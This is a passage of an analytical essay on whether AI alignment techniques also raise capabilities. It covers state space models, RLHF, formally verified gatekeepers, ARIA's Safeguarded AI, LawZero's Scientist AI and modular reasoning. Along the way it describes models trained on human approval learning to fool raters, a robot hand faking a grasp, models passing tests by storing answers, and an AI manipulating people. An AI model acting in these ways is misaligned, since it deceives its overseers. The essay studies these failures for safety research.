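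In December 2023, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presented an architecture that combines H3's block with another standard part of the transformer. Tri Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena. The induction head task was one of two artificial tasks that guided the design. The design's main change was to let the matrices that govern the state depend on the current token, so that the model can keep or discard information according to the input. This rules out the convolution shortcut, but Gu and Dao found another fast method whose computation grows only in proportion to $n$. They reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

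Developers then combined Mamba layers with attention, as Fu and colleagues had done with H3. One example, cited in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025), is Jamba, which appeared in 2024. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models rely mostly on Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, and keep a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) claims that the largest model, which has 550 billion weights, processes text five times as fast as other leading open models and is about as accurate.

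Gated DeltaNet is also a descendant of Mamba-2. Its original paper, listed in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), has the subtitle "Improving mamba2 with delta rule". A Gated DeltaNet layer reads what its memory already holds for a given key, then writes only the correction. Alibaba's Qwen team uses it in three of every four layers of a recent model. The team's paper, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), compares this hybrid with a full-attention transformer at 25 billion weights. The hybrid did better on eight of nine benchmarks and averaged 53.8 against 49.9.

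The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. Moonshot's announcement says K3 is built on a layer called Kimi Delta Attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes as a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet. *Kimi K3*, an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT, reports that the layer takes inspiration from Mamba. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its release, while the two leading closed models scored 60 and 59, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

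The 2023 judgement therefore no longer holds, at least for models whose weights are public. Developers of closed models seldom publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything similar.

It is harder to say how much of this progress to credit to the study of induction heads. State space models and linear attention (an approximation of attention that takes less compute) came from other research, and commercial demand for models that handle long texts would have driven the search for alternatives anyway. The Qwen team cautions that its comparison doesn't isolate the cause of each improvement. People trying to raise capability also have many ways to do it, so one more may add little. But the tasks exposed a specific weakness in 2022, and Gu and Dao were still using one of them to guide their design a year later. Interpretability research probably sped up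 the development of these models somewhat but wasn't necessary for it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a more direct case because the alignment method itself became part of the product. The essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* calls it the most prominent example of alignment research that also improved capabilities.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Nobody had to write a formula for a good one. The researchers hoped the same approach would work for other goals that people can recognise but can't specify.

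OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language in 2022 with InstructGPT. The model first learned to imitate example answers written by contractors. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, using scores from a reward model, a network that had learned from the contractors' rankings of the model's own answers. These two steps are now standard. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released late that year, in a similar way.

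Whether the gain can be separated from the safe design depends on the safety property. Doing what the user asks is hard to separate from the gain, because people found InstructGPT more useful precisely because it followed instructions. A model can easily keep the gain without avoiding harm, and OpenAI's paper reported that InstructGPT generated more toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to produce it. A company can also train the reward model on ratings of helpfulness alone, or on whatever keeps customers subscribing, and the rest of the procedure works as before.

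RLHF also doesn't make a model easier to inspect. It improved standard transformers, so in this case alignment research made the opaque design more attractive.

Christiano defended RLHF research in an essay in January 2023. He argued that researchers would struggle to work on harder alignment problems, such as supervising AI whose work people can't judge, until a basic method works. More advanced proposals, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, also use RLHF. He thought RLHF had little effect on the pace of AI, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and other people would have developed RLHF once it became valuable. Withholding it might have led people to underestimate what AI could do, and made progress more abrupt when they found out. He did not claim that all work on RLHF is good for alignment.

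Critics replied that RLHF had made language models into profitable products, and that ChatGPT's success hastened more dangerous systems by attracting money and competitors. The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. Imitation alone produced a good part of the improvement, as Christiano's argument would suggest, but reinforcement learning added a further gain that users could notice. Nobody can say how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from RLHF and how much from a free and simple chat window. Christiano's point that others would have developed the method reduces the credit for any safety benefit as well as the blame for faster progress.

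The alignment researcher John Wentworth has made a separate criticism of RLHF, that it hides failures. Engineers normally improve a system by noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. A model trained on human approval learns to produce whatever looks good to the raters, including errors they don't notice. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

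The researchers caught that trick, but later evidence suggests that people don't always notice such tricks. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, RLHF made language models better at convincing people who had limited time that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks. A rise in human approval can therefore overstate both the capability gain and the safety gain, though the experiment doesn't show that RLHF does more harm than good overall.

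### Which research produces which kind of gain

*Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* distinguishes improvements within the current paradigm from the discovery of a new one, which explains part of the difference between safety projects. RLHF was an improvement within the paradigm, so opaque systems had the capability gain from the start. The discussion under the essay mentions another route, in which a technique removes an obstacle to selling existing models, as RLHF also did.

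The essay suggests that most interpretability research is poorly suited to gains within the paradigm, because engineers can try a change to a model and see the result faster than current tools can explain it. It gives one counterexample, software that visualises training, which helps engineers try changes faster. The essay's author claims no expertise in the field, but the induction head case fits the suggestion fairly well. The finding did not obviously help anyone tune transformers, and its main known effect on capability came through new architectures.

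However, the gains from a new architecture may carry over to other designs. Mamba and similar architectures changed how a model uses earlier text, but kept the usual loss, the huge training sets and the later reinforcement learning. Poli and colleagues call Hyena a "drop-in replacement for attention", and a part that engineers can put into an existing system can be separated from the design it came from. Premise 1 holds only if the new paradigm includes the safety property and the gain depends on that property.

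The breadth of a project matters as well. Some alignment researchers argue that exploratory work on how transformers function will mostly benefit capability, since more people work on capability and its problems are easier. They prefer narrow work on the values a model acts on, such as adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity to change its behaviour in a known way. Such work gives an indifferent developer less to take. But it can also miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for, which broad exploration might reveal. (Whether to publish broad findings is a further question.)

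Research that builds a controllable design from scratch has the best chance of producing a capability gain that can't be separated from that design, but there are few examples to judge by. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists as an open question whether architectures can become more interpretable without losing quality. The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues built need so much extra compute that they offer developers no net gain to separate from the design. Rewarding a model for each step of reasoning that people can read may be a more promising way to produce an inseparable gain.

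A capability gain is most likely to remain tied to the safe design if people achieve it by reading the model's internal concepts. Suppose engineers could find a faulty concept inside a medical model, correct it and get better diagnoses. A developer who removed the readable concepts could no longer improve the model this way, though a competitor might still copy the improved answers through distillation. This remains hypothetical for Steerling-8B, because the experiments in *Interpretability without actionability* failed to correct the model's errors by changing its concepts.

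## Verifiable designs and machine-checked proof

In a verifiable design, a trusted program checks the output, so the design doesn't need readable concepts like those Guide Labs trained into Steerling-8B. The hard part becomes stating exactly what the program should check.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known scheme for verifiable AI designs. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

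Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give. World models range from a trained black-box simulator to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read. Only the top three levels count as strong guarantees, and red-teaming and ordinary test suites rank well below them.

The AI itself can stay opaque, because only outputs that the verifier approves reach the world. People do need to understand the world model, but it may be much simpler than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are far less complex than the skill of playing chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that making the AI itself interpretable could be easier in some domains.

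They also argue that the scheme would lower the alignment tax over time. Developers have to pay for rigorous tests again with each new system, which tempts them to cut corners. Specifications and verification methods can be reused, so most of their cost falls on the first few systems. This works only if the old specifications still describe the jobs that later systems do.

### A proof that is hard to find and easy to check

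Suppose a drone has to hover at a set height. Let $h$ be its distance above that height in metres and $v$ its upward speed in metres per second. Once a second, a controller sets the next speed to $-h/2$. The world model is

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + v, \qquad v_{\text{next}} = -\tfrac{h}{2}$$

Under the specification, a drone that starts at rest within 2 metres of the set height must stay within 3 metres of it.

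Simulating a thousand flights would leave infinitely many starting points untested. A proof needs some quantity that is large whenever the drone is near the limit and that never grows. The obvious candidate, $h^2 + v^2$, doesn't work. If the drone is 1 metre too high and rising at 0.5 metres per second, this quantity goes from 1.25 to 2.5 in the next second. A better choice is

$$V = h^2 + 2hv + 2v^2$$

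Substituting the next values of $h$ and $v$ gives

$$V_{\text{next}} = (h+v)^2 - h(h+v) + \tfrac{h^2}{2} = \tfrac{h^2}{2} + hv + v^2 = \tfrac{V}{2}$$

So $V$ halves every second. It is also always at least $h^2/2$, because the difference is $2(v + h/2)^2$, which can't be negative. A drone at rest within 2 metres starts with $V$ at most 4. Therefore $h^2$ never exceeds 8, and the drone stays within about 2.83 metres.

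A quantity like $V$ is called a Lyapunov function, and it serves as a proof certificate. Anyone can check it with a few lines of algebra, although finding it takes more work. Engineers have a standard method for a system as simple as this drone, but nobody could write a certificate by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests training AI to search for such certificates while keeping the checker small and trusted.

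The same certificate can be used to check an opaque controller, such as a neural network that proposes the next speed, $w$. Nobody needs to know why the network proposed that speed, because the checker only calculates the new value of $V$, which is $(h+v+w)^2 + w^2$. If the result is above 4.5, the drone could later pass the 3-metre limit, so the checker sends $-h/2$ to the motors instead. When the drone is 2 metres too high and not moving, a proposal to climb at 1 metre per second gives 10, and the checker rejects it. A proposal to descend at 1.2 metres per second gives 2.08, and the checker accepts it.

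### What the proof leaves to the model and the specification

The drone's world model doesn't include wind. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend putting uncertainty about things like wind into the model and making the verifier check every case the model allows. The same $V$ still proves the 3-metre limit if gusts can shift the drone by up to about 0.6 metres each second, but the proof doesn't cover a gust that shifts it by 2 metres.

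They also give a simple formula for cases where the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the real system meets its specification for $n$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over an hour of one-second steps, an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000 guarantees a probability of only about 70%, while one in a million guarantees 99.6%. $\varepsilon$ has to come from evidence about the world, since no proof can supply it.

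The specification can also be wrong. The drone's proof would still hold if the drone drifted sideways into a crowd. Engineers already write good specifications for aircraft controllers and robots, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to state formally. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may track actual harm well until a capable system starts optimising against the proxy.

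The main published criticism, made by Dickson (2024) in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 and whose engineers formally checked that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a bad transistor would not stop the program. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect verification of the code would leave about 80% of the risk.

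Dickson thinks the problem is worse for the threats that people worry about most. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He adds that a proof about a machine is of little use unless the machine's owner can confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Users of a chatbot on a distant server have no way to do this.

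A reader replied under Dickson's essay that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating human bodies. This is a fair point about that example, but the paper also proposes a system that would check whether *any* given sequence stays below a set level of risk, and Dickson's objection applies to that system.

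Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that because every safety strategy rests on assumptions that may be false, it is better to write them down. They also argue that an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world can be modelled well enough. This last argument seems weaker than the others, because an AI might manipulate people very effectively using patterns in its weights that nobody can turn into equations.

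In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. This second objection is weaker against a scheme that checks outputs rather than weights.

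He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't expect explicit software to beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, verifiable designs can compete (premise 2) only on tasks with a precise specification, and opaque systems will continue to handle the rest.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence written after the paper came out, treats Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds as its most substantive critics. It says the approach is meant for AI that may no longer be safe to talk to directly, because it could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another, on a second forum, found most of the plan unready but thought the part about securing software was worth saving. The largest public programme in the area has since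 moved in much the same direction.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple, who was first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It would then use that success to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

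ARIA divided the work into tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. For the machine-learning part, it planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, which would develop AI that could use the tools. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals.

In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire most of the needed abilities by default, so a dedicated team was worth much less. When he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

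According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical projects, which would have put AI in control of physical systems under quantitative guarantees. Existing projects could finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains that had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA explained that the projects were supposed to demonstrate a way of offering AI that was much less risky than a general chat service, but rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

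Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, she moves the £18 million to the tools and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort of proof scaled poorly with the size of the system, but she expects AI to change that.

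The tools would let many AI agents work on the same formal model at once. In the planned database, an agent could add a fact only with a proof of it, so other agents could build on the entry without trusting the agent that added it. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, where errors could still get in. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a funding call under which teams use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, and a separate team tries to break what they build. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

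The ambitious Safeguarded AI programme changed its goal before anyone could tell whether it had met the original one. The cancelled phase would have produced specialised AI within a controllable design. ARIA expects opaque general models to do that work instead, and the programme now consists of tools for checking them. The second stage of the original aim, in which everybody adopts gatekeepers, depended far more on governments and companies than on mathematics, so a better theorem prover would not have rescued it.

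### How well AI writes proofs and verified code

Dalrymple's forecast about general models looks sound so far. The usual test bed is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program, the kernel, can check step by step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), by Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described AlphaProof, a specialised system that learned by attempting proofs in Lean. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. It proved 88.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a test drawn largely from school competitions, but only 49 of 658 problems from the much harder Putnam competition for undergraduates.

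Those systems were trained specially for proof, whereas *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on writing programs together with proofs that the programs met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose software fills in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, where the model only had to supply the proof, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

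General models have gone further in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. Many of them come with Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A reader can trust a checked proof without trusting OpenAI or the model, but still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one described in the manuscript. Proof checking also doesn't establish whether a theorem is worth knowing.

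The manuscripts contain less about software. A mathematical theorem usually has a precise statement, while most programs have no formal specification. Ammann notes that Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that might take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She worries that AI now writes code far faster than anyone can verify it.

### Proof checkers as a training signal

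A proof checker can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning by accepting or rejecting each proof a model attempts. This requires no human rater, so the process can run as long as there are statements to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a loop that also supplies the statements. One model translates informal mathematics into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and both train on each success.

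ARIA plans to release its tools as open source, partly so that frontier laboratories can train on them. Dalrymple argues that a trusted kernel is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists. If the test uses five lists, the model can pass by storing the five answers, whereas a proof must cover every possible list. A careless specification still allows cheating. If it requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

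The case for the release is that it could make verifiable work more common. Companies rarely ask for proofs today because hiring experts to write them is expensive. If ordinary models can produce proofs cheaply, a firm buying a firewall could demand one and check it independently. Dalrymple calls the plan a "win-win" because models that get better at formal proof also make the tools more valuable. Since the buyer's assurance depends on the proof, a competing seller can't offer the same assurance without one.

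The opposing argument is that training against a kernel rewards correct proofs but does not reward the network for being readable. The gain in reasoning ability is also detachable, because a laboratory can use the improved model for any task without requiring proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted an agent that dealt only with a theorem prover and learned little about the outside world, which would limit its opportunities to seek power. Frontier laboratories would apply the same training to models that already know a great deal about people, software and biology.

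The second case better describes the models, while the first better describes what people might build with them. ARIA probably adds little to the models' reasoning ability, since Lean has long been free and both DeepMind and DeepSeek trained on it without ARIA's help. Its more distinctive contribution would be worked examples of specifications for real systems such as firewalls. These would make proof cheaper for customers who already want it, but would not give other customers a reason to ask for it.

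### A verified product and a verified AI

A proof about an AI's output applies only to that output, not to the AI itself. If an opaque model writes a program for a bank and a proof-checking kernel confirms that the program never loses a payment, the bank has a verified program, but the model could still give a customer dangerous advice.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to add numbers. An automated method then extracted the learned algorithm and wrote it as a Python program. The researchers proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those that never appeared in training, so a user can discard the network and run the program instead. However, nobody has extracted a readable program with the abilities of a modern chatbot.

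Even for software, a proof usually covers less than people might assume. Developers can prove that a program resists a whole class of attacks, but proving that it can't damage another system is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach, including any undiscovered bugs.

The drone's checker acts as a gatekeeper. It guarantees the drone's height whatever the neural network proposes, but only while every command passes through it. If someone connects the network directly to the motors, the guarantee no longer holds, because the checker doesn't make the network itself any safer. This kind of control depends on the whole installation, so a copied or stolen model doesn't come with it.

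The distinction matters for premise 3, that developers will use the controllable design in place of opaque systems. Verified products can replace buggy software on a large scale while the use of opaque AI grows, because opaque AI writes the verified products.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

Nobody can write the world model by hand for open-ended questions, so it has to be trained, and a trained model may have problems of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, leads the science at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is working on this. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) argues formally that such a system is unlikely to become dangerous.

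The predictor would learn from text that software has first "contextualised". If a website says a bridge is safe, the software records that the website made this claim on a certain date. Whether the bridge is safe becomes a separate, hidden variable. During training, a component called the Explainer has to include the bridge's actual safety as one possible reason for the claim. If several independent inspectors and a newspaper all say the bridge is safe, its actual safety is a compact explanation for all their claims. The hope is that the predictor learns to answer questions about the bridge without imitating what people say about bridges.

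The other main requirement is "consequence invariance", which means that training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed body of data, but never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would break this rule, since it rewards answers for their effect on raters. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of an action, including those of releasing its own answer.

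A guardrail uses those forecasts to compare the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer when the difference in log-odds is too large. For example, if the chance of harm is one in 1,000 when the system stays silent and three in 1,000 when it answers, the difference is about 1.1. A predictor would be dangerous if it underestimated the odds of harm and so let harmful answers pass this check.

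Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would take many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to training loss. Within each band, they ask what fraction would be dangerous if someone picked predictors at random from the distribution that training starts from. Call the largest such fraction $R$. Training doesn't pick at random, so let $C$ be the most by which it can multiply the dangerous share of a band. Then, at any point in training,

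$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

As a hypothetical example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

The safety case therefore needs more than the inequality:

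- $R$ must be tiny in every band. Bengio and colleagues argue for this by comparing a dangerous predictor to a needle in a haystack.
- $C$ must stay limited. They expect this because consequence invariance gives training no direct reason to look for the needle.
- Nobody may reward or select predictors for their effects on the world, and the code around the predictor must use only explicit, audited criteria.
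- The starting assumptions and the data must be neutral. Nobody may have arranged them to steer the system toward harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove the bound under its stated conditions. They argue that $R$ and $C$ are small but have not measured either in a trained system. The argument about $R$ is more convincing, since random networks can hardly do anything, let alone deceive people consistently. $C$ is harder to assess because errors in a neural network often share a cause. If 100 safety questions each had an independent one-in-ten chance of a wrongly low answer, the chance that all 100 went wrong would be $10^{-100}$. But one learned habit, such as trusting anything written in a confident technical style, might lower many of the answers at once. Bengio and colleagues recognise that ordinary training could favour dangerous predictors by accident in this way, and they count this risk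 as part of $C$.

The paper's safety argument excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Safety is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data, so a hazard that the data doesn't reveal would go undetected. The paper also lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, although the rest of the design depends on it.

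LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". If true, this would be a negative alignment tax tied to the controllable design, because the honesty that makes the predictor safe would also make it accurate. However, the paper makes competitive performance conditional on separate premises, including that factual explanations will win out over imitation in subjects where the training data contains few verified facts. Its accuracy claims also apply as data and computing power increase without limit.

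For its more careful answers, the predictor averages over several explanations that the Explainer proposes. This could take several times as much computation as a direct answer, which would be a large performance penalty in addition to the loss of accuracy. Ordinary chatbots also use extra computation for long written reasoning, so the difference might be much smaller in a fair comparison.

No published result from a trained Scientist AI settles the matter. The papers on LawZero's *Research* page include an overview of the design and a report of experiments on whether existing models, such as Llama and Qwen, can detect changes to their internal activity. LawZero has also proposed experiments to test its safety assumptions. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

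*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies can attach to their existing models, and a vice-president said only that an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude might come at the end. To succeed commercially, a guardrail has to judge harm well and cheaply, which is much easier than matching a general chatbot. But a successful guardrail would make opaque models easier to sell, and it wouldn't show that Scientist AI could replace them.

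## Modular designs and reasoning that people can read

The fourth premise in the case for capability spillovers is that a controllable design stays controllable as it grows more capable. Modular systems built from language models are a good test of this premise. Their developers have improved them quickly, and much of the improvement came from having models write out their work in words people can read.

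### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means splitting a hard problem into small ones, solving each separately and combining the answers. Suppose a dietitian wants to know whether a supplement improves memory in older adults. A single large model could just answer the question. A factored system would work through steps like these:

1. Search for trials and record the search terms.
2. Decide whether each paper reports a randomised trial in people over 60, and quote the sentence that settles it.
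3. Extract the number of participants and the change in memory score, along with the passage that contains them.
4. Combine the results with a standard statistical formula.
5. Write a summary in which every claim points to an extracted result.

The dietitian can check any step without repeating the others. If the summary reports a huge benefit because the system read 4.1 as 41, she can find the wrong number next to the passage it came from, correct it and rerun the last two steps. Each step also needs little context, so a fairly small model may be able to do it.

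Checks matter more as a chain of steps gets longer. If a task has 20 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only about 67% of the time. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the system fixes them, that figure rises to about 96%. Real errors are often not independent, so the true benefit could be smaller.

Elicit, the research assistant that James Brady gives as his main example of an alignment windfall, is a commercial product built on this approach. Its customers stake their reputations on what they write, so they value a traceable answer more than one that only sounds plausible. Elicit models its steps on systematic reviews, the formal procedure that medical researchers use to summarise a body of evidence. When a task is hard to split up, Brady suggests splitting up the checking of the result instead.

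That is decent evidence that some customers will pay for a modular design. It is weaker evidence about whether the design can compete in general, because Brady doesn't compare it with a single large model doing the same work. The language models inside the steps are also still opaque.

Progress in the underlying models could also weaken the case for this design. If a newer model can do steps 2 to 4 better in one go, keeping them separate becomes an alignment tax. Elicit could still keep them separate as long as its customers want to see the intermediate results, but a company whose customers only want the answer would have little reason to.

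### Cognitive Emulation

The London start-up Conjecture had a more ambitious plan. In February 2023 its founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed Cognitive Emulation, an approach to building AI that reasons roughly as people do, without emulating the brain itself. Developers would use as little opaque computation as possible and know in advance what the system could and couldn't do. If the system designed a bridge, for example, an engineer should be able to follow its steps, and any failures should be ones an engineer would recognise.

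The proposal stated aims more than it described a method, and it did not explain how to get human-like reasoning out of language models that don't reason like people internally. By the end of 2024, Conjecture was describing its work as "cognitive software", a set of tools for writing AI applications with the discipline of ordinary software engineering. It had not yet published a benchmark comparison with leading models, so outsiders could not estimate the design's alignment tax. Cognitive Emulation therefore provides little evidence for or against the fourth premise.

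### The argument that language-model agents are comparatively safe

In 2023 Paul Christiano made a more general argument when he explained why he wanted evaluators to publish what they learned about AI agents. A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, adds each output to the next prompt and lets the model use tools such as a web browser. AutoGPT, a popular example at the time, took a goal from the user and prompted the model for one step at a time.

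Christiano thought this was an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, for several reasons. The parts of such an agent solve tasks people can understand and pass results to each other in language people can read. A person would probably approve of each step, because the model predicts what a person would do. Nobody has to give the system a measurable target that it might satisfy in an unintended way. And if agents work better, the world can reach any given level of capability with weaker individual models, which he considered less likely to deceive their developers. He concluded that, at a fixed level of capability, relying more on agents and less on larger models makes AI safer.

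He also argued that because companies were spending billions on larger models and very little on agents, easy improvements to agents were piling up, and somebody would eventually make them all at once. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it down by about half a day later, when fewer easy improvements remained. The two effects cancel out if a day of preparation later is worth two days now, and he thought a later day might be worth more than that. But he accepted that better agents would also attract investment. His overall guess was only tentatively positive, and he advised against working on agents purely to make AI safer.

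A commenter replied that the argument was about a kind of agent that hardly existed. AutoGPT did not really work, and the commenter knew of almost no task on which splitting up the problem beat a well-written prompt. Another reader gave Voyager as a counterexample. It played Minecraft fairly well by writing code, and its developers had shown that its separate components mattered. The commenter's main objection was that the fastest way to better agents would be end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers train the whole model on complicated tasks and reward it for results. This kind of training does not particularly favor reasoning in steps that people understand, and the commenter thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop.

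Christiano disagreed about the direction of development, expecting the gap between a model's snap judgements and its performance with written reasoning and tools to keep growing. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences". He also revised his essay to clarify that he was defending better scaffolding (the software around a model), not better end-to-end training.

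### Which forecast held

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes how a model called R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded correct final answers. They skipped the usual stage of imitating human examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

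But Christiano was right that written reasoning would become more important. DeepSeek compared R1, the finished version of the model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 366 competition problems from 2024. GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score on AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gap. R1 can go back and correct a mistake during its long reasoning, which isn't possible across separate attempts.

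The field ended up with both end-to-end reinforcement learning and readable steps, which neither side had quite predicted. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, discusses whether to welcome this combination. Its author had earlier hoped that companies would train models only to predict text, and would gain further capability by composing many calls to them. Each call would then go to a simple predictor with no training in long-term planning. The essay argues that reinforcement learning removes that reassurance because it rewards whatever reasoning leads to the right result, whether or not the words reflect how the model got there. In a footnote, the author admits to having perhaps been too optimistic about how much companies would do without more capable underlying models.

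A commenter answered that a weaker text generator with long visible reasoning is still easier to oversee than a stronger one that reasons silently, if both are equally capable. The author refused to hold capability equal, arguing that the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level. Both points seem right to me, but the commenter's is about whether the design is more controllable than its rivals, and the author's is about whether the faster progress is worth it.

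### Process supervision

Christiano hoped that developers could use reinforcement learning and still keep a model's reasoning steps readable by rewarding the steps themselves. This approach is called process supervision, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Elicit's founders also argued for process supervision in 2022. If it also made models more capable, developers would have a selfish reason to train models on reasoning that people endorse.

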